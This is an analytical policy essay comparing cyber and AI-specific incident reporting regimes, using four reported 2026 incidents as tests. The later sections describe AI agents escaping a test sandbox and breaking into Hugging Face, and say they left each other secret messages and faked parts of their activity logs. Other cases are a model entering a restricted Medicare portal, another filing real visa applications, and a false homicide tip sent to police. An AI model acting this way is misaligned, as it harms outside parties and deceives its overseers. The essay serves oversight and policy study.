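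| CSET component | What the hospital might report | Is there a place for it in a CIRCIA report? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | An incident, because patients came to harm | No |
| Type of harm | Physical harm, and possibly age discrimination | No, only effects on systems, operations and information |
| Mechanism of harm | Too few older patients in the training data; no trial on the hospital's own patients | No, only exploited weaknesses and an intruder's techniques |
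| Severity factors | Two deaths; 30 people affected, all over 75; six weeks; no way for patients to opt out | Only the duration |
| Technical information | Documents describing the model, the wider system and the training data | Only a description of the affected systems |
| Context and circumstances | The model's purpose, the dates, the place, and the nurses' power to override it | Partly: dates and security defences |
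| Entities and individuals | The vendor, the hospital and the patients, who never used the model themselves | Partly: the hospital and any suspected intruder |
| Incident response | The hospital switched the model off and reassessed everyone waiting | Partly, in supplemental reports |
| Ethical impact | A later assessment of the model's fairness to older patients | No |

The last column is generous to CIRCIA, which wouldn't require the hospital to report a failure that compromised no computer system.

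CSET's list includes documents on training data, which the hospital probably doesn't have, so the vendor would have to supply them. CSET would require both providers and users of AI systems to report, but doesn't specify who must send what. It also leaves a severity scale to later research, and without one a regulator can't easily set a threshold for mandatory reports.

Although it was designed for AI, the list also has no specific field for an agent's instructions, permissions or record of actions, which investigators can need. Pustozerova and colleagues, who asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain, include the agent's memory, tool use, level of autonomy and a trace of its steps. CISA's voluntary AI checklist is better suited to agents in this respect because it has entries for the agent platform and connected systems.

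### The British proposal

In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a dedicated regime. Shaffer Shane noted in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving deployed AI systems since 2014. He argued that British regulators would each collect some reports but probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models, so the technology department would learn of those harms from the news.

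He identified four kinds of incident that the department could not see properly:

- bias, discrimination or misaligned agents in highly capable models;
- failures in the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits;
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists.

A cyber report would rarely cover any of these. The proposed duties fall first on government, which would report failures in its own public services, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. Starting this way would cost less than a mandate on industry and would give officials practice before they imposed one. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, so Britain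 had none at that point.

### The aviation model

Many advocates of AI reporting point to aviation, especially the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates these people, so it handed the system to NASA, which doesn't. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. With some exceptions, such as crimes and accidents, the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of an inadvertent violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it promptly.

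The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. Wei and Heim credit its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Few systems both punish wrongdoing and encourage candour, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. Regulators therefore usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run those meant for learning.

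Both mandatory and voluntary reporting seem necessary. Manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. But mandates usually cover only serious harm, which is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. A system that collected only reports of serious harm would miss most of the events that could warn of it.

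Sceptics doubt that aviation's success would transfer to AI. Airlines fly fairly few aircraft types under common procedures, so one pilot's report of a confusing display can help thousands of others. Unlike AI engineers, pilots also hold licences, which gives them a strong reason to want protection from penalties. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete fiercely and keep technical details secret, and that AI harms spread across many industries. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close relationship between AI companies and their regulator could also let the companies steer the regulator.

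McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that flying became safe because the industry studied its failures, so a good safety record is a result of reporting and not a precondition for it. He accepts that AI failures are more varied than plane crashes. But thousands of AI products run on a few companies' models and may share their flaws, which weakens the objection that AI lacks aviation's common equipment.

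The railways' experience is more troubling for advocates. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, even though railways have standard equipment, certified drivers and a long history of safety regulation. The AI industry could easily respond the same way, which is a good argument for also having a mandate.

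Companies' main fear about reporting incidents is probably lawsuits. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains that a detailed record of how a product hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer wants. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. A separate AI incident reporting system would therefore need legal protections at least as strong as CIRCIA's, and Congress would have to enact them.

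### What public databases catch and miss

Most systematic knowledge of AI incidents currently comes from the news. Anyone can submit press reports to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, and its editors decide which to include. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. Neither relies on companies to disclose their own incidents, and both cover harms that no regulator tracks.

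Existing AI incident databases record what journalists notice. Technical details are scarce because outsiders rarely have them, and near misses seldom make the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Definitions of an incident also differ. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

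Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well news-based counts track actual incidents. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. Monthly totals of these reports from January 2019 to February 2025 had a correlation of only 0.123 with those in the AI Incident Database, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The researchers then used each series to classify every month by how the risk was developing, for example as rare or rapidly expanding. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

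Some of the mismatch is unsurprising, because California's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover and the database includes Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising. But the results suggest that a rise or fall in news-based counts is weak evidence of a change in the number of incidents.

The counts also lack a denominator. If crashes double while miles driven triple, the cars have become safer per mile. California collects data on both mileage and collisions, but nobody has a figure comparable to mileage for most uses of AI. Abraham and colleagues warn that readers may conclude AI is growing more dangerous when it is only growing more common. Mandatory incident reports would not solve this unless companies also had to report how much people use their systems.

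Reports from different countries and databases would be easier to combine if they shared a format. The OECD published a common reporting framework for this purpose in 2025, based partly on the AI Incident Database's work. It has 29 fields, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system. Only a few are required, so a country can ask for more detail and still produce comparable reports. The framework creates no duty to report, and it uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which leaves out near misses. According to McGregor, it has prompted work on formal standards at two international bodies.

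### Designs that borrow from both sides

Some proposals would use parts of cyber reporting in a new institution. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, calls on Congress to create a voluntary AI incident hub, probably at NIST. The hub would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public, and would cover dangerous capabilities and other hazards as well as actual harm.

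The hub's design borrows from the CVE list, the aviation system and the Food and Drug Administration. The hub would take in CVE entries, much as NIST's vulnerability database does now, and its staff would add analysis. Like NASA, NIST doesn't punish the companies that would report to it. Those who report incidents could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports.

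Croxton and colleagues considered CISA as the host for an AI incident reporting hub but saw no reason to think it had the expertise to handle algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological threats. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with the $73.9 million that CIRCIA's mandatory reporting program received in 2024. The hub's weakness is that it is voluntary. Firms that fear lawsuits may not take part, even in return for early access to other companies' reports.

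A group can support both such a hub and CISA. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead on cyber threats to AI companies, and its *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) also backed the two 2024 bills that would have had NIST build or study an AI incident database.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a stricter design, limited to threats to national security. AI providers would have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change their safety and security procedures. The government would have more influence than it would through a voluntary hub, but companies would report to the body that could make them change, which the aviation model is designed to avoid.

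Anyone designing a mixed system also has to decide who should report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't see what happens on other people's computers. They propose collecting reports from everyone in the chain, from the developer to the businesses that deploy the model, and making reporting less burdensome.

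A single form could serve many reporters and several agencies. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each to the responsible agency. Wei and Heim describe it as a way to keep reporting simple for the person filing. An AI version could send a report of a security breach to CISA and a report of a medical triage failure to a health regulator. Its staff would need to recognise both kinds of incident, and each agency would still need the authority and expertise to act on the reports it received.

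After eight years of cataloguing AI harms, McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents and widen the system later. He reasons that they already know how to collect security data and that companies are less resistant to reporting it. He sees H.R. 9333, a House bill from June 2026, as a possible route because it would define the full range of incident terms and begin with voluntary reporting. His plan may well be the easiest to get through Congress, but it would leave harms like the triage failure until last.

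## Where the two sides disagree, tested on the incidents of 2026

McGregor's plan to begin with security incidents depends on governments recognising the ones that AI agents cause. The incidents of 2026 are a first test of whether governments do so, and of each side's wider arguments. The two sides disagree mainly about whether cyber definitions cover AI failures, whether a second reporting system would reveal enough to justify its cost, whether companies will report candidly, and who can analyse the reports.

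### Four incidents

During a hacking evaluation in the summer, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). In a separate incident on 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency in charge of the portal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

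The other two incidents involved Anthropic. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a State Department form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026)). Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic noticed this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer.

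The table shows whether each incident would have required a report. The only official finding is California's on Hugging Face. Every other entry is an interpretation of the legal texts, and regulators or courts could disagree.

| Incident | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face: probably, if it is a covered entity. OpenAI: doubtful | **Official finding:** below the threshold | Unclear, though OpenAI notified the EU |
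| Visa applications | No | No | Probably not |
| Police tip | No | No | Probably not |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably not | Unclear |

### Do cyber definitions reach these incidents?

The Hugging Face breach is the best case for the cyber channels. Hugging Face would be a covered entity if it met CISA's size test or one of the criteria for its sector. The agents plainly acted "without lawful authority". The effects were probably substantial, because the agents got into the company's internal systems. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that nobody yet knew whether the agents had taken customer data.

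Hugging Face would therefore probably have reported the intrusion to CISA within 72 hours, but the report would have described an attacker of unknown origin. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered entity by size, but it would have to report only what happened to its own systems. Its agents went beyond the parts of its research network they were meant to use. OpenAI could argue that the agents had lawful authority because it had told them to hack, while CISA could answer that this authority covered only the test. Even if CISA won that argument, OpenAI would have to report only if the effect on its own network was substantial.

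CIRCIA would have produced nothing on the other three incidents:

- The State Department reports cyber incidents under the separate law for federal agencies, and it said that nobody had compromised its systems.
- Philadelphia's police would probably be a covered entity, since CISA's proposal includes police forces that serve at least 50,000 people. But one false tip hardly disrupts a police force, and this one went to spam.
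- The Australian agency isn't part of American critical infrastructure. OpenAI might be a covered entity, but it wasn't the victim.

The police tip also shows how hard it is to say what an agent had permission to do. Anthropic had banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or making destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and the model's task was to perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model arguably did what its operator asked, through a form open to anyone.

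That is also a problem for a purpose-built definition. Under the October federal guidance, only "uninstructed" actions count as control incidents, so Anthropic could dispute whether the tip qualifies. The visa applications fit that definition much better, because the model had instructions to use the practice form.

These four incidents favour supporters of a separate system in the dispute over definitions, but four widely publicised events are a poor sample. The final CIRCIA rule will show whether CISA has clarified "without lawful authority", and researchers could then apply the rule to a larger set of cases. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute alone recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. If most such cases met the final definition, the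 argument for a new definition would be much weaker.

### State AI laws missed the breach too

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The office doesn't have to tell the public about these incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

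The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, tampers with or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, for example by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
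4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

The gap came partly from a political compromise. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that legislators had weakened a duty to report hacking to cover only cases of physical harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception category could apply.

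Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office added that California never intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow's view may deserve another look. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the breach involved deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the hearing, the AI evaluator METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED thought the law's exclusion for evaluations covered the breach anyway, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. It is harder to determine whether the breach showed a materially increased risk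 of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, and they object that a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but companies won't have to report much more because the definition is essentially the same. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

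The four incidents weaken the case for a separate system, because a law written specifically for AI can miss more than a cyber law if its harm threshold is high. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and their definition probably excludes all four incidents, while CIRCIA would probably have covered the victim's side of one.

SB 53 offers a way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply with the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require reports to California. CIRCIA would be a poor candidate, since it doesn't require developers to report what their models do to others. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, might supply a better one. Its full title, given in *Congress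 moves at tech pace*, mentions both independent evaluation and reporting.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

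A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain which model outputs led to the incident, what inputs produced them and which safeguards failed. CIRCIA's list of report contents does not include most of these details.

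It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The Commission's non-binding guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches. So even a dedicated AI law seems to need a cyber category to cover this incident.

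OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach and voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Such requests are only the first of the AI Office's three graduated enforcement powers (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. In early December the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

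The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both breaches occurred during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies once a test harms outsiders. If it does, the EU's reporting duty has much the same gap as California's.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must report serious incidents to national regulators within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most disruptive events. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) expected the duty to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*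 (2026). Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027.

When Article 73 takes effect, it will limit some duplicate reports. If the provider of certain high-risk systems already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act will require it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The most likely equivalents are NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, and DORA, which covers financial firms. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. DORA requires a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

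Suppose a bank builds its own credit-scoring model. If an attacker corrupts the model and disrupts lending, the bank would report to its financial regulator under DORA. But if the model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank would report under Article 73, since no computer was compromised. This division is sensible, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the Article 73 duty as an early warning system for the authorities that supervise AI products. Those authorities would get fewer warnings if many reports went to cyber and financial regulators that didn't pass them on.

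Article 55 has no similar exception. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reports under NIS2, DORA, the EU's data protection law and two other laws. The portal would not cover reports under the AI Act, so AI companies would still have to file those separately.

### Would a second report be worth its cost?

The answer depends on who has the facts. When Hugging Face was breached, it knew which of its systems the intruders had reached, and OpenAI knew whose agents they were and what they had been trying to do. Reports from the two companies would have overlapped very little, and CISA would have needed both to understand the event.

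If a criminal stole a model's weights from a developer, the developer would have to report the same theft twice, as the victim under CIRCIA and as the responsible company under an AI law. A shared form would help most in cases like this.

State reports need not add much work either, because the three states' definitions are nearly identical. A company could send roughly the same text to all three, and it could skip the California report if California designated a federal standard. To reduce the work further, Arnold and Llerena propose accepting a short notice while a company is still containing an incident and a full account afterwards. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent events.

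Companies that already file under several rules could provide better evidence. If they recorded the staff hours each report took, and regulators compared the contents, the comparison would show how much of the second report was new. Existing complaints about duplication mostly concern victims of cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence of how much work it would take a developer to explain what its own agent did.

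GovAI wants reporting to also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for covering testing and internal use is strong, because all four incidents involved models in testing or research, and a law that applies only after a company releases a model would not cover any of them.

Near misses are a harder case. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found no duty to report them under either SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice calls for near-miss data only if it relates to a serious incident that has already happened. But a broad duty could produce many reports, most of them minor, judging by the 19 unsanctioned actions in ten evaluation runs. Governments could require prompt reports of the most serious near misses and periodic totals for the rest.

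### Do companies report candidly?

AI companies' record of disclosing these incidents is mixed. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let outsiders investigate it. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications itself. But according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the Medicare breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

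A short deadline would fix only some of these delays, because reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI's month-long wait over Medicare would have broken both a 72-hour rule and a 15-day rule, had either applied. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the police tip, then told the police within weeks. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", but most of it came before any reporting deadline would have started, so better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline.

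Companies may share more with one another than with governments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

Companies' fear of lawsuits is also well founded. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

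GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports. A pilot seems better than a permanent safe harbour because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose if they were protected. The protection should probably cover the report but not the underlying conduct, as CIRCIA's does, and a company that delays its report should lose it. Otherwise a developer could use a report to limit its liability for harm its agents caused.

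Independent auditors could test whether a safe harbour works by searching a random sample of each company's logs for incidents and checking how many the company had reported. This would be a better test than counting reports, because a rise in reports could mean either that companies were more candid or that more incidents had occurred. If companies covered by the safe harbour reported a clearly larger share of their incidents than those without it, the policy would be worth keeping.

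### Who can analyse the reports?

The state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which is too little for analysts to do much with. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. A state emergency office is unlikely to have staff who can judge the answers. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on incidents that threaten national security, but some state laws restrict what states may share with it.

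Outside investigators have the skills but depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so they could explain much less about the company than about the agents.

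This supports GovAI's recommendation to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigating every event this way would be expensive, and there is little need to do so for the police tip. But when agents have broken into another company, the developer shouldn't decide which questions investigators may ask.

GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents. The faked logs make both more urgent, because logs may be the only evidence investigators have. The technical groundwork is incomplete. In November, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work.

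CISA's staffing problems don't show that another agency would do better. The government could test whether one would by giving the same records from a past incident to analysts at CISA, NIST and an independent evaluator, without telling them what earlier investigators had found. Each team would try to work out what the AI agents did, why they did it and which safeguard failed. If CISA's analysts did about as well as the others, there would be little reason to send the reports elsewhere.
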